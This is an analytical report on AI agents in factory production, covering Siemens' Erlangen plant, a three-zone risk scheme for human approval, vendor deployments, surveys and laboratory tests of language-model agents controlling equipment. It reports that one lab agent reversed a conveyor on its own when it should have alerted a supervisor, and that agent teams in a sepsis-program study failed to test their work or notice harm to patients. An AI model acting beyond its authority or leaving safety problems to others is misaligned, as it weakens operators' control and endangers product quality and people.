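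The planning agent uses FOX. Planners at Erlangen used to weigh capacity, materials and delivery dates largely from experience. Now, when new orders arrive, the agent generates several production plans and shows planners how each would affect a set of performance measures. A digital twin of the whole plant, a simulation that uses real factory data, tests the plans before anyone puts them into effect. The planner apparently still chooses, but from options the agent generated and by measures someone else defined. If those measures include the cost of changing over a line but not the extra defects after a hurried changeover, a plan that harms quality could look like the cheapest one.

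The second application trains inspection cameras before the product exists. Engineers previously had to wait for physical prototypes, and preparation took several weeks. AI now generates realistic pictures of the new circuit board from its digital twin, and engineers train the vision system on them. If the pictures leave out a reflection or a type of defect, the system may make mistakes on the first real boards. A careful manufacturer would have people check those boards by hand, including the ones the system passes.

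Siemens and NVIDIA both cite cost savings of "up to 20 percent" from the planning agent. Siemens doesn't specify which costs, over what period, or compared with what, and "up to" means 20 percent is the best case. For inspection, Siemens claims up to 85 percent less engineering effort and up to 40 percent less time to market. The closest Siemens comes to a baseline is saying that preparation used to take "several weeks", but it doesn't give the hours of work before and after.

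Independent reporting adds little on this point. *Factory Tour*, an account in the trade magazine Machine Design of a visit sponsored by Siemens, repeats the company's claims that AI, digital twins and robotics raised productivity at the site by 69 percent and cut energy use by 42 percent, but doesn't give the period. Siemens also puts the plant's annual productivity growth at seven percent, and at that rate a 69 percent gain would take nearly eight years. If the two figures measure the same thing, much of the gain probably came before the new agent. *Siemens und Nvidia wollen Fabriken automatischer machen*, a news agency report in Ostfriesen-Zeitung, presents Erlangen as a demonstration of what AI in production could look like.

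The plant already uses more than 100 AI algorithms, but many of them may do narrow jobs. Siemens' fact sheet *Gerätewerk Erlangen (GWE)* (2026) describes robots that pick up randomly placed parts and pack boxes from a range of 10,000 articles. Machine Design found operators there using AI-guided tools alongside fully automated assembly lines.

The first companies to adopt FOX were Taiwanese manufacturers, and most of the results they report are forecasts. Foxconn is building a system of hundreds of specialised agents, which it expects to improve root cause analysis time by 80 percent. Wistron is building agents for surface-mount lines, the closest match to NVIDIA's example. Advantech has already deployed a manager agent in its own factories, but uses it to save energy on lighting, heating and ventilation.

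NVIDIA gives more specific inspection figures for Cooler Master, a maker of computer parts. The software firm Spingence is developing a system for it that finds 99.6 percent of defects and has cut escapes by 78 percent. If both figures describe the same inspection, it now misses 4 in every 1,000 defective products, down from about 18. NVIDIA doesn't give the number of false rejects. A system can catch almost every defect by also rejecting many good products, which someone then has to recheck.

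### Amberg by 2030

Siemens plans to go further at its site in Amberg, Germany. It is investing around €200 million in a new building for a factory that it aims to complete by 2030 (Siemens, 2026). The company wants production to be "self-learning" and autonomous, but describes it as only partially controlled by AI. The AI would use real-time data to coordinate orders, material transport and plant control, and driverless vehicles and humanoid robots would handle logistics. Siemens hasn't specified which quality decisions it would leave to people.

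Some of the technology could come from the company's Autonomous Factory Lab in Nuremberg, a research and demonstration facility. Siemens (2025) reports that Audi began using virtual controllers developed in the lab for production in 2025. These controllers are software that runs the control programs a factory would normally run on dedicated industrial computers.

About 2,400 people work for the Siemens business that will use the new factory. The company promises them extensive training for their changed tasks and says it wants to safeguard jobs at the site. At Erlangen it already offers fully paid retraining, for example in mechatronics (a combination of mechanical and electronic engineering), to staff whose jobs have changed because of robots.

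Operators' own accounts of working with these agents are scarce, but the metalworkers' union IG Metall has described an earlier reorganisation at Amberg. *Spiegelei* (2026), its newsletter for Siemens staff there, reports that a restructuring of the Digital Industries business cut 272 jobs. The central works council, which represents employees across the company, negotiated a social plan for the people affected, and an existing agreement protected them from compulsory redundancy. The local works council then advised staff until there was a solution for every position. This shows that Amberg's staff have representatives with experience of negotiating over major changes. It is not evidence of what AI will do to jobs at the new factory, which a different business will run. Before 2030, the representatives could also negotiate over who may overrule the AI or stop a line, and how much time an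 operator gets to check a recommendation before signing it.

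## A proposal to sort agents' actions by risk before asking for approval

How long an operator can spend checking each recommendation depends partly on how many arrive. Panigrahi (2026), in *The Real Constraint on Agentic AI Is the Control Logic Around It*, argues that most factories handle this badly because they either let an agent act freely or require human approval for every action. Panigrahi proposes sorting actions into three risk zones instead, so that people spend their time on the decisions that need it.

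The Institute for Supply Management, an American association for purchasing and supply chain staff, published the proposal on August 25, 2026. Dijam Panigrahi, who wrote it, is co-founder and chief operating officer of GridRaster, which sells spatial computing software to manufacturers. He supports it with industry reports and comparisons with process control, and describes no factory that has tried it.

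### Proceed, Pause and Escalate

An action's zone depends on its risk and its novelty, meaning how much the case differs from those the agent has handled before. In the Proceed zone, the agent acts without asking, because the action is low-risk and the agent has carried it out successfully many times, as with scheduling routine maintenance. In the Pause zone, for moderate risk or moderate novelty, the agent keeps collecting data, logs its reasoning and waits for a quick confirmation. In the Escalate zone, for high risk or high novelty, a person reviews the case before anything happens on the factory floor.

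Reordering a consumable usually belongs in Proceed. If an agent on a circuit-board line orders too much of the usual solder paste, someone has to store it or send it back. But ordering a cheaper paste from a new supplier belongs in Escalate, because it could affect every joint on every board.

Panigrahi doesn't discuss temperature changes, but the process window is a natural boundary. Raising the oven temperature by two degrees within the window might start in Pause and move to Proceed after the agent has made the same correction a few hundred times. A setting outside the window would go to Escalate. The limit should apply to the temperature itself as well as to the size of each change, because an agent that may add one degree without asking could otherwise do so ten times in a night.

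Stopping a line is harder to classify. Panigrahi contrasts a routine reorder with a line stoppage after an out-of-spec sensor reading, and complains that both often go through the same approval gate. An earlier version of the proposal, Manufacturing Business Technology's *The Real Bottleneck in Agentic AI Is Not the Model*, makes the same comparison. The comparison implies that a stop needs more scrutiny than a reorder. But while a person reviews the stop, the line keeps running and may keep making bad boards. Toyota lets machines stop by themselves for this reason. A factory could put stopping in Proceed and restarting in Escalate, because restarting exposes more product to the fault. This wouldn't suit every process, since a sudden stop can ruin whatever is in the oven.

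Panigrahi doesn't specify what the agent does in the Pause zone if nobody answers. If it goes ahead after five minutes, the operator is on the loop, with a short time to intervene before the action. If it keeps waiting, Pause is an ordinary approval gate with less paperwork. On a night shift with no engineer in the building, whether the oven temperature changes could depend on this setting, so a factory would need to choose it separately for each type of action.

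### When a review is worth its cost

Panigrahi gives no formula for drawing the boundaries, but simple arithmetic helps. Reviewing a proposal pays when:

p·d·L > c + (1−p)·f·V

The left side is what the review saves on average, where p is the chance that the agent's proposal is wrong, d is the chance that the reviewer catches the mistake, and L is the loss the factory then avoids. The right side is what the review costs. The reviewer's time costs c. If the proposal is right, there is also a chance f that the reviewer rejects it, and the factory then loses its value, V.

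Here is an illustrative example. An agent proposes a new oven temperature, and 2 percent of such proposals are wrong (p = 0.02). A wrong one would cost $5,000 in scrapped boards. A review takes $4 of an engineer's time. The engineer rejects 5 percent of good proposals (f = 0.05), each worth $100. If the engineer catches 60 percent of the mistakes, then:

saving: 0.02 × 0.6 × 5,000 = $60

cost: 4 + 0.98 × 0.05 × 100 = $8.90

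The review is clearly worthwhile. Now suppose the engineer is overloaded and catches only 10 percent of the mistakes:

saving: 0.02 × 0.1 × 5,000 = $10

The cost is still $8.90, so the review barely pays. Over forty requests in a shift, the attentive engineer saves the factory $2,044 on average and the overloaded one saves $44. If d falls below about 9 percent, the reviews lose money. An overloaded engineer would probably also spend less time on each request and reject fewer good ones, which would lower the cost. Approving everything would eliminate false rejections, but the reviews would then catch nothing.

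The values of d here, including the 60 percent, are invented. Researchers have measured how often factory inspectors catch an AI system's mistakes, and their results are a better guide.

By the same formula, a reorder can go ahead without review. If the worst outcome is a $50 return fee, an attentive reviewer saves 60 cents on average, less than the cost of opening the request. The formula also supports letting an agent stop the line without approval. Suppose 30 percent of the agent's stops are false alarms that cost $300 each in lost output, while a justified stop prevents $2,000 of scrap. With d at 0.6 and the other figures unchanged, reviewing each stop saves $54 and costs $74, mostly because the reviewer sometimes overrules a justified stop. The calculation leaves out the boards the line makes while the request is pending.

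Sorting matters most when the reviewer's time is limited. Suppose an agent makes 60 proposals in a shift and the engineer has one hour to review them. Ten could each cause a $5,000 loss, the other fifty could each cause a $50 loss, and 2 percent of each group are wrong. If the engineer spends a minute on each proposal and catches 10 percent of the mistakes, the review prevents $105 of losses on average. If the engineer skips the fifty small proposals, spends six minutes on each of the other ten and catches 60 percent of their mistakes, it prevents $600 on average.

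This advantage depends on sorting the dangerous proposals correctly. An agent that mistakes a serious fault for a routine one will probably also underestimate the risk of its remedy, so the proposals that most need review could be the ones it sends to Proceed. A factory can reduce this danger by assigning each type of action to a zone in advance, with rules that the agent cannot change. Novelty is harder to rate in advance, but a separate program could at least check whether current readings are outside the range of past ones.

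### Why the error rate is hard to know

With the attentive engineer in the example, review is worthwhile whenever the agent's error rate, p, is above about 0.3 percent. An agent would have to make about 1,000 proposals without a mistake before the factory could be 95 percent confident that its error rate is below that figure. At forty proposals a shift, this takes 25 shifts, and the result applies only if the next thousand cases resemble the last thousand. A new product, a worn nozzle or an update to the language model can change p suddenly. An average can also hide differences between cases, since an agent that was right on 990 routine proposals and wrong on all ten unusual ones would have an error rate of only 1 percent.

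Someone also has to find out which proposals were wrong. If the agent lowers the oven temperature and a weak joint fails at the customer's site eight months later, the factory may never connect the failure to the change. And when an engineer rejects a proposal, nobody learns whether it would have worked.

Better records help somewhat. *Industrial Agentic AI* (2026) describes maintenance agents that compare a machine's behaviour before and after a repair and record the outcome. A factory can also test an agent on past cases where staff already know the answer. Rajkumar Mylvaganan of the car-parts maker ZF recommends such evaluation sets in IIoT World's *Agentic AI in Manufacturing*, an account of a 2025 panel discussion. But past cases are mostly faults that someone solved, so they may be easier than new ones.

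The factory can calculate p from the agent's confidence only if the agent is well calibrated. For example, 98 percent confidence gives a p of 2 percent only if about 98 of every 100 answers the agent gives with that confidence are right. To check this, the factory needs the same outcome records that it lacks for p. The agent's confidence also reflects only the data it has, so stencil wear that no sensor measures can't lower it.

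An engineer might instead ask the agent the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. IIoT World's *How Much Should Factory AI Do on Its Own?* suggests that a language model asked one question a thousand times will give a different and probably wrong answer at least once. This is a rule of thumb, not a measurement. Repetition can reveal these errors, but if the stencil caused a defect and the agent has no stencil data, it may blame the oven every time.

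Another option is a second agent that looks for faults in the first one's work. *Physics-Grounded Multi-Agent Architecture for Traceable, Risk-Aware Human-AI Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) describes a system for computer-controlled machining in which a "critic" agent checks whether a recommendation is coherent, physically plausible and within safety bounds, and whether its evidence is complete. If the critic can't verify the recommendation, it asks for a revision or passes the case to a person. This is better than relying on the first agent's confidence, especially when the critic tests a number against a fixed physical limit. But both agents can make the same mistake if they work from the same incomplete data. Some laboratory systems also test a proposed change in a simulation before anyone approves it.

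### The case for approving every step

Thor Wuest, a professor of mechanical engineering at the University of South Carolina, and Mojtaba Farahani, a postdoctoral researcher there, want more human checks than Panigrahi does. They developed a framework in which several agents work together to recommend maintenance. One agent might collect and clean a machine's data, and another might analyse it and suggest what to do. A human expert checks the results at each step before the work continues, according to the university's *AI that assists, not replaces*.

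Farahani's reason is that experts provide judgement, accountability and final approval, which an agent cannot fully provide. Wuest points out that a mistake can cause faulty parts, high costs and, in the worst case, a death. The three-zone proposal only partly addresses these concerns. Panigrahi would also send a potentially fatal decision to a person, but the factory would first have to recognise the danger, which isn't necessary when a person approves every step.

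Checking each step also gives the expert more than one chance to notice a mistake. Suppose an agent starts with data from the wrong machine, and the expert has a 60 percent chance of noticing at each of three checks. If the checks are independent, the expert will catch the mistake about 94 percent of the time (1 − 0.4³ = 0.936). But the checks may not be independent, because an expert who has approved the data is unlikely to question it two steps later.

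Farahani and colleagues have so far validated the framework on manufacturing datasets. The next stage is a trial in the university's own test factory. Tests on datasets can measure how accurate the agents' analysis is, but not how carefully experts review results when they are tired and have already read dozens that day.

Panigrahi thinks universal approval fails because operators who must sign off on every reorder and minor deviation stop judging each request and start "approving by reflex". Panigrahi compares this to inspecting every item on a line, and argues that beyond a certain number of checkpoints, each new one makes the factory less safe. The argument is plausible, and the example with 60 proposals shows how this could happen, but Panigrahi's evidence is weak. The main source is research by the firm Digital Applied, which recommends treating the rate of human oversight as a measure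 of trust in an agent. That doesn't show that operators' attention falls as requests increase, or at what point.

The two positions partly concern different jobs. An expert who reviews a few maintenance recommendations a week can check every step, but an operator who gets a request every few minutes can't.

Some software suppliers still favour requiring human approval for every change. In a talk hosted by NIST, Andre Wegner of Authentise set out the rule that nothing enters an approved baseline without a person's approval. This adds little work when engineering documents change only occasionally.

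*AI Agents On the Machine Shop Floor* (Panchal, 2026) takes a third approach and sorts actions by type. An agent may draft a quotation, suggest a schedule, complete quality paperwork and flag trends. A person approves prices and production priorities, and qualified staff decide whether to accept parts, sign them off or dispose of those that fail. This fits ISO 9001 better than sorting by risk alone. Releasing a cheap, familiar part might qualify for Proceed, but the standard requires a record of the person who authorised the release. A factory that adopts the three zones would therefore need an exception for release, or a named person who authorises it in advance under fixed conditions.

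### Who draws the boundaries

Panigrahi wants operations leaders, the people who oversee the process, to set the thresholds between zones. Suppliers want software that works for many customers, and IT departments care most about uptime and security. Neither knows what an unnecessary stop or a missed fault would cost on a particular line. The plant knows the formula's L, V and c best, but the supplier may have a better estimate of p because it can collect data on the agent's mistakes from many plants.

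A production manager whose bonus depends on output has a reason to put more actions in Proceed, a further difficulty that Panigrahi doesn't discuss. Quality staff should have to agree to any threshold that affects product quality, just as a production manager can't normally loosen a test limit alone.

Panigrahi also suggests three measurements to show whether the thresholds work, including the trend in the escalation rate (the share of cases the agent sends to a person) and the time people take to resolve those cases. Panigrahi treats a flat escalation rate as a warning that the agent isn't learning to distinguish routine cases from unusual ones. But the rate should stay flat if the share of unusual cases stays the same, and a falling rate could mean that the agent has become overconfident. A very short resolution time suggests that people are approving cases by reflex, although some cases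 are easy.

The last test is whether the cases the agent marks as uncertain are the ones that later need correction. Panigrahi considers it close to the clearest. For this test, the factory must also check a sample of the cases the agent was sure about.

None of them measures d directly. A factory could measure it by occasionally adding proposals it knows are wrong and counting how many of them the reviewers catch, as long as the control system blocks these changes even if someone approves them. If reviewers catch two out of twenty, the approval gate gives the factory little protection.

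### Bayer, Arch Systems and Bosch

Staff at Bayer, the German drug maker, can now ask an AI agent for a production report without entering the cleanroom. Previously, they could see the plant's process data only on fixed dashboards at cleanroom computers, according to Axendia's *From the Factory Floor to the Data Control Plane* (2026). More than 15 years of that data were stored in a historian, a database of measurements over time. The engineer who had installed the original database led the team that built tools defining which data the agent can request. Since the agent only reads data, it can safely work without approval, though a wrong report could still mislead the person who asked for it.

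IIoT World's article, which the software company HighByte sponsored, also describes an agent in HighByte's Intelligence Hub, the software that connects Bayer's assistant to its process data. This agent edits data pipelines, the software that carries measurements from machines to databases and other programs, and doesn't adjust Bayer's production process. It can propose about 80 percent of the configuration work. The user accepts or rejects each change, and HighByte promises full human review before any change takes effect. The software also has a fully autonomous mode, but HighByte's chief technology officer, Aron Semle, said of it, "I don't think we're totally ready for it."

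Editing a pipeline can be risky even though no machine moves. An edit that swaps the readings of two ovens, for example, would mislead every operator and agent that relies on them. Panigrahi's scheme would have to count such an edit as high risk wherever people or machines use those readings to set the process. Axendia says that going from an insight to a validated action, such as issuing a maintenance order, is still "an area to watch" in drug manufacturing.

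Arch Systems, which sells AI software to electronics manufacturers and others, lets its agents act alone on some tasks and has them ask for approval on others. For root cause analysis, the agents search logs and manuals and draft what chief executive Andrew Scheuermann calls a "pre-written report", which operators validate before anyone acts on it. *Arch Systems Accelerates AI for Large Manufacturers* (Fraser, 2025) describes one agent that identifies the machine most likely to be causing an anomaly and recommends a correction. Fraser also reports the company's claim that its system can match or surpass human experts at this work. Customers include the contract manufacturers Flex and Jabil, but the chief operating officers of both sit on Arch's board, so the two companies' support for the product is not independent evidence.

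Labelling downtime, or recording why a machine stopped, needs much less human involvement. I-Connect007's *Arch Systems to Showcase AI-Powered Automated Downtime Labeling* describes it as running "with minimal operator intervention". Arch Systems (2026) reports that automatic labelling now covers over 90 percent of downtime on lines with machines from Fuji, up from about 30 percent. That figure counts all labelled downtime, and some of the labels may be wrong. A single wrong label does little harm, so labelling seems a good candidate for Proceed. But a thousand labels that attribute downtime to the wrong machine could mislead the agent that writes the root cause reports, and an operator reading a report would be unlikely to check the labels.

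*Factory 2030 runs on more than code* (Jung, 2025) reports that supervisors on some factory floors now coordinate both agents and people. Norbert Jung heads Bosch Connected Industry, the manufacturing software business of the German group Bosch, but writes here about factories in general. Jung describes agents that present options, show their reasoning and defer to people when their confidence is low. These agents are given tasks, benchmarks and performance reviews. Jung calls the arrangement "human on the loop" but also says that operators remain in control, without specifying which decisions require their approval. In a statement carried by Automotive World, Bosch says it uses agents in its own plants to monitor equipment, predict maintenance and plan staff schedules.

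Jung's example of a scheduling agent, which can rearrange shifts and reassign workers in real time, shows how a staffing decision can affect quality. If the agent moves an experienced printer operator to another line, the replacement may not recognise the early signs of a worn stencil. A supervisor would probably know this, but the agent's data might show only that both workers have the same qualification.

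Bosch's *Agentic AI in production* describes teams of agents that work under humans or under a coordinating agent, so the supervisor may not be a person. Jung asks who is responsible when an agent makes a mistake but leaves the question open. If an agent performs badly, a factory might change it or withdraw its permissions, but somebody still has to explain the scrap to the plant manager.

### Surveys of autonomy in plants

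There seems to be no independent survey of how many production decisions plants let agents make without approval. Most available figures are about preferences or plans, and they often come from companies that sell the software.

In a survey of 369 manufacturers, 53 percent preferred AI "copilots" that assist people, 22 percent preferred autonomous agents and 25 percent were unsure. Researchscape ran the survey for Rootstock, a business software company, whose product chief reported the results in Smart Industry's *New survey says manufacturers prefer AI copilots over autonomous agents*. The survey's investment figures are for 2024, so the answers predate most of the agents now on the market. Respondents also had no middle option comparable to the Pause zone.

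By contrast, Smart Industry's *Study* reports that 74 percent of respondents in a later study by Tata Consultancy Services and Amazon Web Services expect agents to make between 11 and 50 percent of routine production decisions without human approval by 2028. Both companies sell AI services, and the figure is a forecast. The range includes both a plant that automates its reorders and one that automates half its routine decisions.

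Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026), a survey of 3,235 senior staff across six industries and 24 countries, found that 74 percent of companies plan to deploy agents and 21 percent have a mature model, meaning a system of rules and responsibilities, for governing them. Panigrahi cites the report to claim that about three-quarters of manufacturers intend to deploy agents within two years, while only about one in five has a model reliable enough to run unsupervised. But the survey didn't measure whether the AI was reliable, and its figures aren't specific to manufacturers. They do support Panigrahi's broader point that many firms are adopting agents faster than they are deciding how to supervise them. Industry Today's *Manufacturers Need An AI Control Tower* reports that in manufacturing, 79 percent of boards have approved AI investments, but only 42 percent have formal policies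 for governing AI.

Firms seem to have become more cautious about letting agents change software on their own. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026), where "production" means software in live use, reports surveys of organisations that deploy autonomous agents. In August 2026, 56 percent allowed some changes to go live after automated checks alone, or planned to within a year, down from 75 percent in July. Part of the drop could come from a different mix of respondents. Still, a programmer can often restore the previous version of a program within minutes, while a factory that has soldered 300 boards at the wrong temperature has to rework or scrap them.

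## Laboratory tests of language-model agents that control production equipment

Companies that sell agents seldom publish how often those agents choose the wrong action. Researchers disclose more, and failures on their test rigs don't affect customers' orders. Groups at the University of Stuttgart, at Siemens and the Technical University of Munich, and at the University of Texas at Austin have let language models run or tune production equipment. The Stuttgart group used physical machines, while the others used simulated lines.

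### One control cycle, step by step

*Control Industrial Automation System with Large Language Model Agents* (Xia, Jazdi and colleagues, 2024) describes agents that run the stations of a small modular production line in Stuttgart. One agent runs a storage station, which takes parts off shelves and sends them out by conveyor.

For example, an agent may have to fetch a white plastic cylinder. When a carrier for the cylinder arrives at the start of a conveyor, the signal from proximity sensor BG56 changes from 0 to 1. A program called the data observer turns this signal into a timestamped sentence: "BG56 detects a carrier at the infeed of conveyor C1." The sentence goes into an event log, and each agent receives only the entries about its own station.

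The agent's software then assembles a prompt for the language model from the agent's role, a description of the sensors and machines, the functions the agent may call, an operating procedure and recent events. Under the procedure, the agent must move any carrier at the entrance to the point where a robot arm loads it. The model outputs JSON, a text format that other programs can read, with a short reason followed by a command. Here the reason is that a carrier has arrived, and the command is `conveyor_1_run('forward', 13)`, which runs the conveyor forwards for 13 seconds.

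Next, a command handler reads the answer and matches the command to a function of the machine. An invented function name should fail because it has no match. But the handler checks only whether the machine can carry out a command, so a command to run the conveyor backwards would pass even if it made no sense. Researchers watched the experiments in case the agent gave such a command.

Finally, the handler calls the function through OPC UA, a communication standard for industrial machines, and the conveyor starts. Its movement produces new log entries, and the cycle repeats.

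Engineers make quality decisions in this cycle before the agent acts. They choose which changes in the data produce a sentence for the agent, so if they write no rule for a slow conveyor, the agent receives no information about it. They also write the operating procedure in ordinary language. Editing it changes how the machine behaves, just as editing a PLC program would, so a factory should require the same approval for both.

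### How often the Stuttgart agents chose the right command

The researchers built a test by having a person operate the line by hand while the system recorded the events. This produced 100 cases, each with a situation, the correct command and a reason for it. The operating procedure covered 68 cases. The other 32 were unexpected events, such as a missing part or a failed sensor, for which the prompt gave no instructions. The model's command counted as correct if it matched the reference, and human raters scored its reason from 1 to 5.

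The researchers tested several models before and after training them further on the cases. The table shows the percentage of correct commands for six of the models.

| Model | Routine cases | Unexpected cases | All cases | All cases after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 41 | 81 | 100 |
| Llama-3-70B | 87 | 50 | 75 | 95 |
| Qwen2-72B | 85 | 38 | 70 | 66 |
| Qwen2-7B | 63 | 69 | 65 | 97 |
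| Llama-3-8B | 53 | 3 | 37 | 96 |
| Mistral-7Bx8 | 34 | 19 | 29 | 45 |

Before extra training, GPT-4o got every routine command right but only 13 of the 32 unexpected ones (41 percent). Handling unexpected commands is the main reason to add an agent. With only 32 cases, GPT-4o's true success rate on them could plausibly be anywhere from about 26 to 58 percent, so its result is not clearly worse than Llama-3-70B's 50 percent.

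The doctoral thesis *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (Xia, 2026) gives an example of a wrong command from an experiment with a language-model agent. When a conveyor failed to move forwards, the agent ran it in reverse for two seconds, "attempting reverse to clear potential jam," when it should have alerted the supervisor. An experienced operator might have tried the same thing, so the agent arguably exceeded its authority rather than misunderstood the equipment. Apparently nobody had told it to refer a failed conveyor to the supervisor. A factory that wants an agent to leave certain problems to people needs to write this into the agent's instructions or, better, not give the agent the function for reversing the conveyor.

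On the unexpected cases, GPT-4o gave the correct command in only 13 of 32, but raters scored its reasons 4.0 out of 5 on average. Even if they gave the reasons for all 13 correct commands a 5, the reasons for the 19 wrong ones must have averaged at least 3.2. A supervisor who approves any command with a sensible-sounding reason would therefore let many wrong commands through.

Training raised most of the scores sharply, but the researchers trained and tested the models on the same 100 cases, so a model could do well by memorising the answers. Xia and colleagues defend this by arguing that a machine repeats the same tasks most of the time, so it matters whether a model can learn them. This is fair for routine cases, but a model that has trained on the correct response to an event is no longer being tested on an unexpected one. Qwen2-72B got worse after training with a less resource-intensive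 method, and a seventh model, Mistral-7B, produced unusable text after training.

An earlier experiment in the thesis tested whether an agent could plan a whole production sequence. Of 50 plans by an older OpenAI model, 48 ran without error and 44 made the right product, but only 3 avoided unnecessary steps. Four plans therefore ran without error but did not make the right product, and a system that checks only for errors would miss them. The original paper describes the plans as 50 samples for one example task, while a later chapter of the thesis describes 50 distinct tasks, which would be a broader test.

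All these models are at least two years old, and current ones would probably score higher. The 2024 paper concludes that a model with less than 100 percent accuracy isn't reliable enough to control a line directly, but could propose actions for a supervisor to approve. Xia's thesis also recommends human supervision, and it recommends conventional control for simple, repetitive work.

### Agents that run a simulated factory

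*LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (Köhle, Anicic and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could complete entire orders. The factory is a simulation based on a real demonstration line, with six modules around a hexagonal conveyor. A typical order is for a plate with five wooden blocks of specified types and orientations. One module supplies plates, two insert blocks and one inspects the result. The last two remove blocks from rejected plates and hand over finished ones for delivery.

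All the agents used Gemma 4, an open model with about 31 billion parameters, which ran on a single workstation. The researchers compared three ways to organise them. In one, a single agent controlled the whole factory. In another, a coordinator ran the conveyor and gave tasks to an agent at each module. In the peer-to-peer version, the module agents passed plates and messages to one another without a coordinator. Each version attempted nine challenges ten times, making 270 runs in total. A run succeeded if the agents delivered the order.

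This system has a stricter check than the one in Stuttgart. Before each decision, software works out which actions are physically possible and hides the rest from the agent. For example, the agent can't request an inspection until a plate is in the inspection module. But some of the possible actions can still be bad ideas, such as inserting another block from a module full of defective ones.

Six of the challenges were ordinary production tasks, and the agents completed 179 of 180 runs. One task started with an empty block magazine, so the agent had to request a refill and wait for an operator to confirm it. In this task, the operator carried out the agent's request but made no decision about quality.

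The other three challenges involved faults that no machine reported. The table shows how many of the ten runs succeeded.

| Fault | Single agent | Coordinator | Peer-to-peer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One module holds only defective blocks | 10 | 2 | 9 |
| A module reports inserting blocks but inserts none | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| The conveyor reports moving a plate but leaves it in place | 4 | 10 | 5 |

The agents had no instructions for these faults, but they could compare expected results with actual ones. After repeated inspection failures, the single agent guessed that the first module's blocks might be defective and switched to the second module.

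The coordinator handled the same fault badly. In the failed runs, it sent plates back and forth between assembly and inspection until time ran out. Its two successful runs took 258 and 292 tool calls, while an agent that already knew about the defective blocks would have needed only 18. The coordinator did much better with the broken conveyor, its main responsibility, where it sent the plate around the hexagon in the other direction.

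Averaged over all nine challenges, the single agent and the peer-to-peer version each succeeded in 93 percent of runs, and the coordinator in 87 percent. The gap was wider on the three faults, where the first two succeeded in 80 percent of runs and the coordinator in 63 percent. Ten runs per challenge is a small sample. An agent with a true success rate of 74 percent has a 5 percent chance of succeeding in all ten.

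The measure of success does not count waste, so an agent that builds and dismantles four bad products before delivering a good one gets the same score as an agent that succeeds on its first attempt. Soldered components are harder to remove than wooden blocks on a plate. None of the challenges included an inspection station that makes mistakes, so the agents could trust every rejection.

Before each decision, agents also received an up-to-date description of the factory, including the location of every plate. When the researchers withheld this description from the single agent, its success rate with the broken conveyor fell from 40 to 20 percent, because it couldn't tell a real fault from its own mistake about where the plate was. On a physical line, the accuracy of the description would depend on the sensors.

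Köhle and colleagues suggest an alternative in which agents write a production program and test it in simulation, and an engineer approves it before it runs on real machines. But there would then be no agent that could work around a silent fault during the shift.

### When each agent does only its own job

The coordinator's loop shows how a team of agents can fail even when each one does its job. The assembly agent inserted blocks and the inspection agent rejected the result, but for most of the runs no agent concluded that the module itself was the problem. Köhle and colleagues didn't test why.

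Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied a similar problem in software and consulting work rather than on a production line. In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. The researchers made it impossible to meet both targets, so the agents had to choose between missed cases and unnecessary treatment, much as an inspection camera's settings trade missed defects against false rejects.

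The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all using the same model, with about 30 runs for each model and arrangement. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's detection rate for sepsis cases was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with two other recent Claude models and 5 points or less with two less capable ones. But in a task that involved recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. So a test of a single agent is a poor guide to how a team of agents will behave.

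Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, to notice that it would harm patients and to try to fix it. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from psychology for people's tendency to leave a problem to others when several could deal with it. Across the models, the single agent scored 24 points higher than the team in the sepsis task. Once the researchers accounted for testing, noticing and fixing, the gap fell to 4 points. The same analysis explained much less of the gap in the news task.

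Naming one programmer as safety lead, with responsibility for the whole system and permission to change any file, raised the team's sepsis score by 26 points on average. Combining this with a written safety specification from the manager was the most reliable remedy and raised the score by 32 points. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. Group chat helped somewhat with two of the models but was also unreliable.

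All the models came from one company, and software is easier to test and repair than a manufactured product. Still, the finding matters for designs such as NVIDIA's, which assigns inspection, transport and diagnosis to different agents. A factory could make one agent responsible for the finished product, but letting it change anything on the line would be far more dangerous than letting an agent edit any file. The agent might instead have access to all the quality data and the authority to stop the line, while a named person decides what to change.

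### Letting a simulation approve changes

In the Siemens simulation, an agent took about four seconds per tool call on a simple order. That is fast enough to route a plate but too slow to control the tension of a moving film in roll-to-roll manufacturing. In this process, a line unwinds a long sheet, called a web, from one roll, prints or coats it, and winds it onto another. Manufacturers use it to make flexible electronics, printed sensors and functional films. Poor tension control can wrinkle the web, misalign the layers or damage the material.

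In *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents design and adjust a conventional controller, which then runs the motors. One agent builds a simulation from the line's past data. Another tests three types of controller in the simulation and selects the best, and an adaptation agent improves the settings once the controller is running on the line. A fourth agent monitors performance, and a fifth runs calculations for the others. All of them can look up control theory and equipment documents in a database.

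The adaptation agent compares the line's behaviour with the targets, looks for the cause of any difference and proposes new controller settings. The system must test every proposal in the simulation before using it on the line. A proposal passes only if it meets three conditions:

- The motors' torque, and how quickly it changes, stay within limits.
- The controller performs better than with the current settings.
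- The tension and speed stay close enough to their targets even if the simulation's physical parameters are somewhat wrong.

If the proposal passes, the system deploys it and records the reasoning and results. Otherwise the agent has to revise it. Li and colleagues write that people retain oversight, but the adaptation procedure has no step where a person approves the new settings. Responsibility therefore shifts to whoever chose the limits and built the simulation.

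Details of the conditions can matter a great deal. To decide whether performance has improved, the system combines the tracking error (in newtons), the overshoot (in percent) and the settling time (in seconds) into a single number:

score = √(error² + overshoot² + settling time²)

A lower score is better. In the paper's simulated comparison, the overshoot was around 16 percent and the error about 0.4 newtons, so overshoot largely determines the score. Suppose the current settings give an error of 0.4, an overshoot of 16 and a settling time of 1.6, for a score of 16.1. A proposal that doubles the error to 0.8 but cuts the overshoot to 15 scores 15.1, so it counts as an improvement. If the product depends more on steady tension than on overshoot, this rule could allow a change that makes quality worse. An engineer could avoid this by setting a separate limit for each measure.

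### When the simulation differs from the line

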